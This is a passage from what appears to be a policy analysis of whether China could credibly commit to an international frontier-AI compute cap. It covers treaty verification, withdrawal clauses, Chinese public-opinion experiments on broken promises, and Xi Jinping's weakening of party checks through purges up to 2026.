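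Research would be even harder to inspect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the new techniques in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers still need bigger, more visible facilities to find out which are useful.

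### Secrets that get in the way

An inspector who can see enough to confirm that a data centre is within the cap may also see how its owner trains models, or what the army uses them for. Companies fear losing their technical lead, and governments fear exposing weaknesses to an enemy. Each government might therefore refuse the inspections that would make its promise believable, even if it did not intend to cheat.

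Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that cryptography can solve much of this problem. Two governments could agree on a piece of code, run it on one side's private data and show the other side only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a version in which each participant kept its data secret. But Harack warns that the commercial technology behind such checks might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

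For the most sensitive cases, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both countries oversee. Each country's computers would produce a digital fingerprint of their work as they ran. The neutral centre could later confirm that the country had handed over the real data, then test it against the rules without revealing it. Harack expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. It could make inspections easier to accept at declared sites, but secret sites would produce no fingerprints to check.

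### Why a closed society may be harder to inspect

The worked example gave every regime the same p_f, which favours China. Koopmanschap and Barten's list of sources on data centres includes building permits, company documents, electricity records and surveillance flights. In China, the government that might be cheating also controls most of these sources. They use an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low, partly because it misses Chinese facilities.

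Suppose the same treaty gives a p_f of 0.9 in the United States and 0.6 in China. With F at 120, the American promise is credible for gains from cheating of up to 124, but the Chinese promise only for gains of up to 80. If cheating is worth 100, regime type determines which promise is credible, even though domestic punishment is only a small part of either total. The foreign penalty on China would have to exceed 153 to offset the weaker detection there.

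A treaty could narrow the gap by giving inspectors the same rights everywhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which can't refuse, but no member has ever used this right. The United States would not be fully transparent either, since it has classified facilities and secretive companies. Of the 4.5 million AI chips that public data don't link to a particular company, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and the rest to owners elsewhere.

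Whistleblowers and reporters act as unofficial inspectors who can find things that satellites can't. Suppose 500 people know about a secret project and each has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 39 percent. If fear of the police cuts each person's chance to one in ten thousand, the chance of exposure drops to about 5 percent. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may need to know about a secret project, which would make leaks rarer in both countries.

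Scher suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. The American securities regulator gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Money may do less for a Chinese engineer whose parents can't leave the country, so the offer to families matters. Scher also proposes interviewing researchers and suggests that their own government might oversee the interviews to prevent mistreatment. In China, that oversight could also stop researchers from speaking freely.

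A free press gives insiders a way to report a breach if official channels fail, and it lets foreign governments learn about the breach without revealing their own spies. But the difference between open and closed societies is one of degree. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986. Israel, a democracy, kidnapped him and imprisoned him for 18 years. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed a secret uranium enrichment site in Iran, which had no free press. Exiles and defectors may do the same for a Chinese project, but Washington couldn't count on them to do it within the few months a training run might take.

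### Leaving the agreement

A government that fears a breach will want to know how it can leave the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found that none listed conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most only set rules for a single member that wants to withdraw.

Finke recommends that an AI agreement between China and NATO members last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members could not agree on these conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

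The four months come from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a frontier data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so the members would have time to respond. But a member that has been cheating may already have a secret data centre running. If Washington found one in China and then had to respect the cap for another four months, it would fall further behind.

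The right to withdraw still helps a worried partner. It makes the threat to end American restraint more believable, and it gives a Chinese leader who no longer wants the cap a legal alternative to cheating. Finke argues that members are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. But a leader who expects to escape detection would rather cheat than withdraw, because cheating keeps the United States under the cap.

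Finke assumes that neither side could switch off the other's chips and that governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Under those assumptions, F in the worked example seems closer to 10 than to 120, so the exit clause would need stronger penalties behind it.

Treating withdrawal and breach separately would also make sense. The long notice period for withdrawal would protect China from a change of president, but after a confirmed breach the other side could suspend its own limits at once. Someone other than the accuser would have to confirm the breach. Russia, for example, justified suspending its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, by alleging that the United States had not complied.

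A fixed end date also weakens the penalty for breach as the date approaches. Suppose the foreign penalty of 120 consists of five years of American restraint, worth 24 a year to China. With one year left, China would have only 24 of that to lose, and the largest gain that the single-party regime would resist falls from 116 to about 30. A late breach would probably bring a smaller gain too, since the United States would soon be free to catch up. Even so, the members would be safer if they decided on an extension well before the last year.

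Finke also expects the members to raise the cap gradually instead of removing it all at once. This fits Powell's point about concessions, because each small increase would change the balance of power only slightly, and a country that caught its partner cheating after one increase could refuse the next.

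## Would the Chinese public punish a broken promise?

If inspectors exposed a forbidden training run, China's leader might have to worry about ordinary citizens as well as foreign governments and his own colleagues. Citizens can't vote him out, but large crowds alarm the Communist Party and could give his rivals a reason to move against him. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that Beijing often tells other governments that popular nationalism limits how far it can compromise. If the public also cared about promises of restraint, that would add to D, the domestic punishment for breaking one.

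### How a permitted protest ties a leader's hands

In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss (2013) studied how China's government uses protests against foreign countries. She argued that allowing protests can make a dictatorship's tough stance more believable. It is much easier to keep students on campus than to clear thousands of them from the streets, and a crowd that came to denounce a foreign government may turn on its own if its leaders seem to give in. A leader who allows a march therefore makes it riskier for himself to back down. Foreign diplomats can see him take that risk and infer that he would probably have stopped the march if he had been planning to compromise.

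Weiss compared two crises between China and the United States. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States called it a mistake. Beijing let students march on the American embassy, where they threw stones and trapped the ambassador inside for days. In April 2001, an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. This time the authorities prevented protests.

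In Weiss's account, American officials took the 1999 protests as a sign that Chinese leaders could not easily let the matter drop, and the lack of street protests in 2001 as a sign that they wanted a settlement. But the crises also differed in other ways. In 1999 the United States had destroyed a Chinese embassy, while in 2001 China was holding Americans whom it could release in return for a carefully worded letter of regret. The two cases therefore can't show how much of the difference in American beliefs came from the protests.

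Protests are also a risky way to put pressure on a foreign government. *Media Freedom, Nationalist Protests, and Audience Costs* (Krosin and Shaver, 2024) presents a mathematical model that assumes a larger protest is more likely to make the foreign government back down, but also more likely to turn against the regime. Suppose a leader values winning a dispute at 10 and would lose 40 if the crowd turned on him. A small protest raises his chance of winning by 20 percentage points and has a 2 percent chance of turning on him, so it is worth 2 minus 0.8, or 1.2. A large one raises his chance of winning by 50 points but has a 20 percent chance of turning on him, so it is worth 5 minus 8, or minus 3. He would allow the small protest and ban the large one, even though the large one would impress foreigners more.

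Krosin and Shaver give the example of Hu Yaobang, the party's general secretary in the mid-1980s. Students protested against Japan in 1985, and many thought the government's response was weak. The next year, protests turned against the regime, and senior party figures forced Hu out. This is a rare case in which public anger helped bring down a Chinese leader, but it did so through the party elite. Japan was at most part of the reason, because the students of 1986 were also demanding political reform and Hu's colleagues blamed him for being too soft on them.

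Even if foreigners believe that public anger has made China more determined, they may not give way. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 international affairs experts across the Indo-Pacific about a hypothetical crisis between their own country and China. They gave their views before and after reading that Beijing had issued a public threat, led a wave of online outrage and allowed demonstrations. Afterward, they thought China was more likely to use force and less likely to back down. But Chubb found that their policy preferences generally shifted against Beijing's interests. Since the experts read about the threat, the outrage and the demonstrations together, the survey can't show how much the demonstrations added.

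Weiss's theory also covers reassurance, which is closer to what an AI agreement needs. According to ChinaFile's description of her later book, *Powerful Patriots*, a government that represses nationalist protests shows that it is willing to spend political capital at home for the sake of cooperation abroad. If Chinese students wanted to march against an AI cap and the police stopped them, Washington would have some evidence that Beijing wanted the cap at the time. But suppressing a protest, unlike permitting one, doesn't make it more dangerous for a leader to change his mind later.

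### How much approval a retreat costs

Survey experiments can test whether Chinese citizens object when their government fails to follow through. The largest, *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (Li and Chen 2021), surveyed 5,375 adults online in three waves. In the first two waves, in 2014, 3,261 people read about one country invading another. Some read that China stayed out. The others read that China backed down after threatening to push out the invader, or after going further and using its forces.

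The scenario came from an earlier American experiment by Michael Tomz, so the two countries can be compared. In their 2018 draft, Li and Chen report how much disapproval rose, in percentage points, compared with staying out:

| What the government did before backing down | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed force | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force, without casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
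| Used force, with casualties | 13 | 32 |

Chinese respondents punished an empty threat nearly as much as Americans did. Fearon's model assumes that the penalty grows as a crisis escalates, but it did so only among Americans. Li and Chen suggest that the Chinese public gave the government some credit for showing its strength, even when it later retreated. If so, a Chinese leader who sends ships doesn't make it harder for himself to back down, at least as far as public opinion is concerned.

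Backing down raised disapproval by about 6 points among party members and 11 among non-members. Li and Chen think this casts some doubt on Weeks's argument that insiders hold the leader to account. But China's roughly 100 million ordinary party members are a poor proxy for the few hundred people on the Central Committee.

Leaders can reduce the penalty by the way they present a concession. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) asked Chinese respondents in 2015 about a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which their leader made concessions. Approval rose above the baseline for making concessions if he promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, pointed to the harm war would do to the country's development, or accepted United Nations mediation. It fell below the baseline only when he backed down under American military threats, and the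 drop was largest among nationalists and hawks.

*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of vague threats that came to nothing. They also thought better of restraint when the government said it would bring future success. A leader can therefore sound tough without committing to a specific action, and later present caution as patience. China's past behaviour fits this. *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* (Tønnesson, 2023) argues that over three decades Beijing has tended to back down, amid heavy rhetoric, when it risked a major conflict.

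More recent experiments also suggest that the government can manage public anger. In *Managing Nationalism* (2024), Quek and Samuel Chan tested arguments that China's government uses to contain anti-foreign feeling. The arguments made people more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when they didn't like that rival any better, but had less effect on the most patriotic respondents. In *Win-Win Deescalation* (2024), an experiment during the trade war with the United States, Quek and John Koo found that Beijing could reduce public disapproval of a retreat by presenting it as a win. This worked less well if Washington also claimed a win, even when the United States had backed down.

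The Chinese public is therefore a weaker constraint than the 12-point penalty suggests. A government that controls the news can choose which explanation for a broken promise most people hear, while an American president's opponents will offer a less flattering one.

### Public anger mostly pushes against concessions

Nearly all these experiments test whether the public would punish a leader for being too soft on a foreign rival. In five surveys, Weiss found that Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, and that internet users and elites were even more hawkish. Opinion may have hardened since then. In *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*, Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang found in 2022 and 2023 that the invasion was associated with a modest rise in Chinese support for using military force.

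A hawkish public can make a leader's threats more believable, but it could make it harder for him to sign an AI cap, which his critics might describe as letting the Americans decide how advanced China's technology can be. It could also make the cap easier to break, because people who disliked the concession would have little reason to object if he abandoned it.

How Washington negotiated might therefore affect whether the cap lasted. The tighter export controls that McGuire wants would raise F, but Quek and Johnston warn that trying to force China to back down by imposing costs could make it even harder for its leaders to do so. Their experiment involved military threats, and people may react less strongly to a ban on chip sales. Still, a Chinese leader would find it easier to defend a cap that applied equally to both countries and came out of talks at the United Nations. An American president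 who boasted of having made China stop would make the cap harder to defend.

A leader who wanted to keep the cap could also take advantage of the public's taste for bluster by denouncing American technology policy every week while quietly staying under the limit. American officials would then learn little about his compliance from what he told the Chinese people.

### Punishment for breaking a promise to cooperate

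Li and Chen's third survey wave is the best evidence that Chinese citizens care about promises as well as threats. In May 2015, they asked 2,114 people about a hypothetical United Nations peacekeeping mission. Some read that China had stayed neutral, and others that it had promised to take part. Those in the second group then read that China had sent its peacekeepers, failed to send them, or sent them and withdrawn halfway through. The mission failed in every version, so respondents were not simply rewarding success.

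Disapproval was 7.3 points higher if China never sent the troops than if it stayed neutral, and 10 points higher if it sent them and then withdrew them. It was no higher if China kept its promise. When Li and Chen asked disapprovers why, 62 percent of those who gave a valid answer mentioned the damage to China's international reputation and credibility. Another 19 percent said the failed mission would hurt China's own interests.

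This promise was meant to benefit another country, and breaking it made the government less popular. But unlike an AI cap, it was a promise to do something, and China broke it publicly. Most people who disapproved were worried about China's reputation, which a secret breach of an AI cap would not damage until somebody found out.

Li and Chen also asked all their respondents whether countries must keep their word. About 78 percent said they must, 17 percent said it depends on the situation, and 5 percent said national interests come before everything else. One respondent who said it depends added that China could respond in kind to countries that broke their commitments. A leader caught breaking an AI cap could appeal to that view by saying the Americans had cheated first. If the evidence on both sides was classified, few Chinese citizens would be able to check the claim.

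The 78 percent may also be too high, because Chinese respondents sometimes treat a survey like an exam and try to guess the standard answer, according to an essay in China Leadership Monitor. "Countries must keep their promises" sounds very much like a standard answer. The comparisons between randomly chosen groups are more reliable, because a general habit of giving safe answers affects every group. They could still understate the penalty if people are especially afraid to criticise the government when it has done something embarrassing. Researchers disagree about how common such fear is. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* describes earlier studies that used list experiments, in which people report how many statements they agree with but not which ones. One found no sign that people were hiding their views of the party, and another found that they were.

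*Type II Audience Costs* (Quek 2017) is closer to the case of assurances, because it examined what leaders lose when they enter a conflict after promising not to fight. It divided the loss into two parts, the penalty for being inconsistent and the loss of the approval that people give a leader who stays out of a war. In the American experiment by Levy and colleagues, presidents lost less support for breaking a promise to stay out than for dropping a threat.

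The division into two parts matters for AI because the public might like what a leader does when he breaks his promise. Suppose a leader who promises peace and then goes to war loses 8 points of approval for being inconsistent and another 10 for the war itself, or 18 in total. If he broke an AI cap, he might lose the same 8 points for inconsistency, but he could gain 10 if people were proud of the new model. He would then be 2 points more popular than if he had kept his word. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the results of an experiment about war can't simply be applied to a training run. The second part would lower his approval only if people valued the cap itself.

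The closest test in China is a survey experiment by Han and Fu, in *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*. Each Chinese respondent reads one of eight versions of a territorial dispute, and in some of them the government escalates after pledging restraint. Han and Fu expect respondents to disapprove of this inconsistency. They also test whether the government can reduce that disapproval by blaming foreign interference or a betrayal of trust. Their conference abstract gives these hypotheses but no results.

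None of these experiments shows that the Chinese public would punish a leader for breaking an assurance about technology. The peacekeeping results make some disapproval plausible if people learned of the breach, accepted that China was at fault and saw the harm to its reputation.

### Who would hear about a broken AI promise

News of a breach would have to get past the censors first. *Strategic Censorship?* (Chung, 2025) studies how Chinese state media cover complaints about China's trade practices. State media give prominence to provocative complaints from hostile countries, which tend to make readers defensive. They play down complaints from other countries, which might make readers suspect that their own government had done something wrong.

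If an AI breach received the same treatment, the evening news might present an American accusation as another attempt to hold China back. A report from neutral inspectors would be more persuasive to Chinese readers, so censors would be more likely to suppress it. Neutral inspectors could still help convince other governments, but treaty negotiators could not count on them to inform the Chinese public.

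People who heard about a breach would still have to act on it. When Li and Chen asked what people would do if they were unhappy with China's foreign policy, 40 percent said there was nothing they could do. Another 17 percent would complain on social media, 11 percent would complain to the government or the official media, and only 2 percent mentioned protest. Party members with degrees were the most willing to express disapproval, and many preferred official channels. Their complaints might matter if they reached senior leaders, but a stated intention to complain is a much weaker sanction than removing a general secretary.

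Suppose inspectors had a one in three chance of finding a secret training run, the news had a one in four chance of reaching the public in a believable form, and the resulting anger had a one in five chance of causing the leader serious trouble. The public would then add one in sixty to p_d. Even if D were 100, this would add less than 2 to the right-hand side of the inequality.

In the United States, campaigners might keep pressing for AI limits between crises. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that China has no independent network of digital rights groups, labour unions, parents' organisations, investigative journalists and public-interest lawyers that could openly challenge both the state and big technology companies. Since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012, the government has crushed independent organisations and jailed human rights lawyers. Experts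 can still give advice, and citizens can complain online within limits, but Wang thinks neither can put organised pressure on the state.

Wang cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. On these figures, a smaller share of people in China than in the United States would seem to want a cap for its own sake. Wang warns against taking this enthusiasm at face value, because censors have removed articles that criticised the country's AI policy. The law professor Lao Dongyan lost access to her social media account after warning that a national digital identity system would expand the state's control over people's lives.

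The censored articles that Wang lists don't show hidden support for a cap on training. One was a call for the government to allow foreign AI tools, another was about whether China was becoming an "AI island", and a third raised concerns about the quality of creative work. The first two are about China being cut off from the world's AI, not about AI becoming too powerful. Many people may also like AI because it is cheap and useful. We don't know what Chinese citizens would think of a cap if they could debate it freely, and a leader deciding whether to cheat would care more about the opinions people can express now.

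China's government does respond to some public worries about AI. Wang notes that people can discuss job losses and scams, especially if they present them as matters of responsible governance. A Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not legally fire a worker on the grounds that AI had taken over the job. Beijing can also act quickly against chatbots designed to make users emotionally dependent. Local officials sometimes respond to the public too. Chen, Pan and Xu, in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, sent online requests to 2,103 Chinese counties, and about a third of the county governments responded. They were more likely to respond if the sender threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials.

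Bigger protests have occasionally preceded a change of national policy. In November 2022, people in several cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns, and the government dropped most of its controls the following month, although the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering. People knew about the lockdowns firsthand, just as a worker knows about losing a job or a parent knows about losing savings to a scammer. But ordinary citizens would not notice if a model had used ten times more computation than a treaty allowed.

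This could change if an AI system caused a disaster in China or put millions of people out of work. Beijing might then limit AI to calm the public, and the limit would hold mainly because cheating had become less attractive to the leadership (a lower G in the inequality). Foreigners would have reason to trust the limit as long as the public stayed worried. But people who want protection from layoffs and fraud may be satisfied with rules on how companies use AI, which would leave the government free to train a more powerful model for the army.

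## Can the party and the legislature still constrain Xi Jinping?

If Chinese citizens can do little about a broken promise, it is up to the officials around Xi Jinping to hold him to his word. Earlier leaders' officials had some means of doing this. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, became China's dominant leader. He blamed the disasters of Mao's rule more on a system that gave one person too much power than on Mao himself.

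### The limits that grew up after Mao

Deng and his colleagues introduced compulsory retirement, fixed terms and term limits, as Shirk (2018) recounts in *China in Xi's "New Era"*. They also had the Central Committee, the Politburo and its Standing Committee meet regularly. The 1982 state constitution limited a president to two five-year terms.

The next two leaders, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, had to share decisions with the rest of the Standing Committee. *Chinese Politics in the Xi Jinping Era* (2016) describes each of them as the "first among equals". Both also gave up power while still alive, which is rare in a communist state. Jiang left his three top posts between 2002 and 2004, and Hu left his in 2012 and 2013. The party had picked Hu and Xi at least five years before they took over, so other officials knew who the next leader would be and had time to accept him. In 2007 and 2012,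 the Central Committee held informal polls on who should join the leadership. Many observers think Xi became Hu's successor because he beat Li Keqiang in the 2007 poll.

The party wrote down retirement rules for lower officials, but no document set an age limit or a term limit for the Politburo or the general secretary. In 1997 Jiang got rid of a rival, Qiao Shi, by making 70 the retirement age for Politburo members, then exempted himself at 71. In 2002 the party lowered the age to 68, which forced out another popular figure, Li Ruihuan. Hu's advisers hoped he would write a two-term limit for the general secretary into the party's constitution, but he never did.

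Jiang was probably the strongest restraint on Hu. Czin (2025) writes in *China Against China* that Jiang had surrounded Hu with cronies, so many of Hu's attempts to change policy failed. *Balances, Norms and Institutions* similarly argues that informal balances of power and agreed party norms mattered much more than formal institutions throughout the period, and that leaders kept trying to escape both by promoting their protégés. Such checks depend on the people who provide them, and by 2018 Jiang was 91 and Hu was staying out of Xi's way.

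### How the limits went

Xi broke with the succession custom at the party congress of October 2017 by not promoting a successor. He also replaced the informal polls with interviews, 57 of which he conducted himself. In those interviews, an official who might have voted against one of Xi's candidates in a secret poll had to object to Xi in person.

In March 2018 the National People's Congress voted by 2,958 to 2, with three abstentions, to remove the two-term limit on the presidency. Esarey and Han, in *The Xi Jinping Effect*, write that this made it possible for Xi to become a "perpetual president". The presidency is the weakest of his three posts, and he could have given it up and still run the party and the army. The vote mattered mainly because it showed other officials that he did not intend to leave.

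Xi took a third term as general secretary in October 2022, at 69. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, who were both 67 and could have stayed on under the old custom, left the leadership. General Zhang Youxia stayed on the Politburo at 72. Xi filled the Standing Committee with men who had worked for him or owed him their rise, and none of them was an obvious heir. The following March, the legislature gave him a third term as president by 2,952 votes to none.

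Xi consolidated power with the consent of many in the party elite, according to a 2023 analysis for the United States Institute of Peace by Suisheng Zhao, a specialist in Chinese foreign policy. Zhao argued that they thought Hu's leadership was too weak and divided to deal with corruption. They may have wanted a stronger leader without expecting to lose the means of replacing him.

### The purges

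Xi's campaign against corruption also targeted his rivals. He accused six powerful men of plotting to seize power, among them Zhou Yongkang, who had run the police and intelligence services. Shirk counts almost 1.4 million party members punished by late 2017, including 17 full members of the Central Committee. NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026) puts the total at 7.9 million people by October 2026.

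Those first targets mostly belonged to other leaders' networks. Since 2022 Xi has also removed people he promoted himself, including a foreign minister, Qin Gang, and a vice chair of the Central Military Commission, He Weidong. The most striking case is Zhang Youxia, a general who had stayed past the usual retirement age. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) describes him as a close ally of Xi. On 28 August 2026 he and Liu Zhenli, the head of the military's joint staff, lost their seats on the state military commission. That left two active members out of seven, including Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

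The party expelled both generals on 21 September. The army's newspaper then ran an editorial saying their expulsion had eliminated a political danger, as reported in The New Indian Express's *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026).

The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October. By then, the party had removed 37 of the 205 full members named in 2022, according to a count in IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026). Nearly 20 more were absent, although only three of them were formally under investigation. Only 162 full members attended, even though the party had promoted alternates to fill earlier vacancies.

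At that meeting the Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 people, which the Politburo had already decided on. The communiqué, *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), published on the Chinese military's news site 中国军网, lists 16 military officers among them. One was Zhong Shaojun, who had been Xi's aide since Xi ran Zhejiang province. The Politburo was therefore deciding who could stay on the Central Committee, which is supposed to choose the Politburo.

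Xi may be purging on this scale because he is so secure that he can destroy anyone, including old friends, or because he met real resistance in the army and struck first. Outsiders can't tell which, because nobody has published evidence for the charge of disloyalty, and the party makes the same charge against plotters and people who were merely in the way.

Either way, Xi's colleagues are now less able to act against him. Meng and her colleagues argued that an ally with his own armed following can make a ruler keep a bargain, and Zhang Youxia was the closest to such an ally in Xi's China. The only other officer on the commission is Zhang Shengmin, whom the October meeting promoted to the Politburo. He made his career investigating other officers, so he is unlikely to have a loyal following among them.

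The purges have also given many people a grievance. Magaloni would expect this to encourage plots, but anyone who started a plot would risk approaching an informer.

### Geddes's questions in 2026

In Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China’s strongman* (early 2018), Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright asked questions like Geddes's about appointments and the security services in China. They concluded that Xi had "not yet crossed the threshold into personalist dictatorship" but was moving closer to it. Much of the evidence that he had not crossed it has since weakened.

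Even before 2022, personal loyalty to Xi seemed to decide who reached high office, and he seemed to largely control the choice of the party's top leaders. The Politburo Standing Committee chosen that year removed most of the remaining doubt. Still, Xi promotes people from within the party, where competence also counts, and their careers, contacts and reputations don't all come from him.

Frantz and her co-authors pointed out that Xi had no security force loyal to him alone, unlike Vladimir Putin with Russia's National Guard. Xi may not need one. The People's Armed Police, which puts down unrest, used to answer to both the government and the military commission, but now answers only to the commission, which Xi chairs. Shirk adds that Xi deals with internal security directly, which makes a coup less likely. In 2022 Wang Xiaohong took over the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the ordinary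 police. He had been a police chief in Fuzhou when Xi was the city's party secretary.

However, these forces obey Xi as the holder of an office. If the Central Committee voted him out, commanders would have to choose between him and the party. Putin's guards would face an easier choice. But the committee would first have to hold such a vote, and Khrushchev's colleagues voted him out only after winning over the head of the secret police.

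Third, most senior officials could probably survive the leader's fall, because a new leader would need the party's provincial secretaries and ministers. In this respect China still looks most like a single-party regime. Czin thinks a difficult succession is unlikely to bring down a party that survived the Cultural Revolution and the crisis of 1989. Xi's closest associates would be in more danger, because a successor might do to them what Xi did to the followers of Jiang and Hu. These associates now hold the top posts, and the risk they would face if Xi fell makes them less likely to restrain him.

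### What the personalism scores can show

Published scores offer limited help. The dataset that Geddes, Wright and Frantz released in 2014 stops in 2010, two years before Xi took over. The assessment in Good Authority drew on a newer index with eight components, but it described China without giving a score.

Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, write that Xi and Putin have "systematically removed institutional checks and balances". This is their reading of events, since their data also end in 2010. They measured the economic cost of such a change in other countries. From 1961 to 2010, average annual growth was 2.4 percent in democracies, 2.31 percent in autocracies with working institutions and 1.37 percent in personalist ones. They attribute the gap to some mix of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. The low investment fits Gehlbach's earlier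 work with Keefer on how strong parties reassure investors.

One data series that does extend into Xi's years comes from V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, and scores how far a government portrays its leader as having extraordinary gifts. Jadeja (2022), in *China’s ‘Historical Resolution’ celebrating Xi Jinping*, reports that China's score was very high under Mao, fell substantially after him and was close to Mao's level again in 2017.

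The score measures propaganda, which can exaggerate a leader's power. Hua Guofeng, who succeeded Mao, had his portrait hung beside Mao's all over the country, yet he lost control to Deng within a few years. The rise in Xi's score fits with everything else we know about him, but it doesn't by itself show that his colleagues can't remove him.

### A strong party may still be an obedient one

Scholars who think Xi rules personally and those who stress the party often disagree less than they seem to. Shirk calls Xi's rule a return to "personalistic" dictatorship. Zhao describes a "Xi-in-command" model in which Xi punishes people who tell him unpleasant truths, so mistakes get corrected only when he sees the damage himself.

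Czin is more impressed by the system. Xi has put people he trusts in senior posts, who can give him unwelcome news in private, and he plays his aides off against one another to learn what is happening. After Donald Trump's first trade war caught the leadership unprepared, Beijing had countermeasures ready for the second. Other scholars argued in 2018 that Xi's personal power had not come at the party's expense, and the party has expanded its control over the government, the courts and business.

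A party can be disciplined, well informed and good at learning from mistakes but still be unable to overrule its leader. Czin writes that the Chinese Communist Party's design tends to "empower rather than constrain the top leader". China could therefore score high on both of Wright's scales, party dominance and personalism. Czin's account would reassure a foreign government about the party's competence. Officials might warn Xi that breaking an AI cap would bring back American export controls, but they could not stop him from breaking it.

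Xi enforces the party's many rules on other people, and the October 2026 meeting fits this pattern. The Central Committee adopted a long resolution on discipline and called for tighter rules on how the heads of party bodies use their power. It also called for stronger "centralized, unified leadership" from the top, in the words of China Military's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026).

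One good argument that the party still restrains Xi is that a leader who fears his colleagues will not propose things they would reject, so an outsider would never see them refuse. In 2017 Xi kept to the retirement age of 68 even though it meant losing Wang Qishan, the ally who ran his anti-corruption campaign. He also left men linked to Jiang and Hu on the Standing Committee. Shirk suggested that he might have been protecting himself against a backlash. If so, his colleagues were constraining him without casting a vote. But he made Wang vice president a few months later, and in 2022 he dropped both concessions with no visible consequences.

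A blocked appointment would therefore be much stronger evidence about whether Xi's colleagues can stop him than a unanimous vote. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that they can. If they can, Xi would consult them first, so his proposals might pass unanimously 95 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if they can't. Seeing one unanimous vote would raise the analyst's estimate that they can't stop him from 50 to 51 percent. Now suppose that somebody blocks Xi's choice for a senior post, which might happen at 20 percent of congresses if his colleagues can stop him and at 2 percent if they can't. The analyst should then be about 91 percent sure that they can.

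Appointments are a good place to look for evidence of constraint, because outsiders can see who got which job. Choi, Givens and MacDonald compared the strength of Xi's faction with that of Jiang's and Hu's factions at similar points in their rule, to test whether one dominant faction was replacing the old balance between several. A Standing Committee in 2027 with two or three members Xi had not sponsored would be a sign of bargaining. So would an investigation that stopped short of a powerful official, or a change to a policy that Xi had recently and publicly ruled out changing. A published limit on the general secretary's terms would be stronger evidence, if Xi then obeyed it.

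The end of China's Covid controls in late 2022 shows how hard such cases are to interpret. Xi had personally defended the controls, then abruptly dropped them. His colleagues may have insisted, or he may have changed his mind once the virus was out of control.

The state of the party may also limit Xi without any threat of punishment. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society told NPR that the focus of the October meeting suggested Xi was unlikely to risk using force until he felt more comfortable with the party. A leader who doesn't trust his generals has a reason to avoid war, but less reason to avoid a secret training run, which a small team could carry out under his supervision.

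### The record of the National People's Congress

The legislature could in theory vote Xi out of the presidency, but its full session has never rejected a law or nominee that the leadership put to it.

Deputies to the National People's Congress submit thousands of proposals a year, mostly on practical matters such as roads, schools and hospitals, and government departments have to reply. The leadership learns from these proposals what people in each province are unhappy about, without allowing an opposition party. The Congress's standing committee, which meets every couple of months and passes most laws, can also delay legislation. In April 1999 a plan for a fuel tax fell one vote short, and it passed six months later. A property law was expected to come to a vote in 2006 but was delayed after a Beijing law professor accused the drafters of betraying socialism, and it passed in 2007.

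Deputies used to express some dissent even in the full session. In 1992 they approved the Three Gorges Dam, which Premier Li Peng had championed, by 1,767 votes to 177, but 664 abstained, so about a third of those present withheld their support. The dam went ahead anyway. When deputies voted on Xi's term limits 26 years later, only two opposed the proposal, which the public had first heard of just two weeks earlier.

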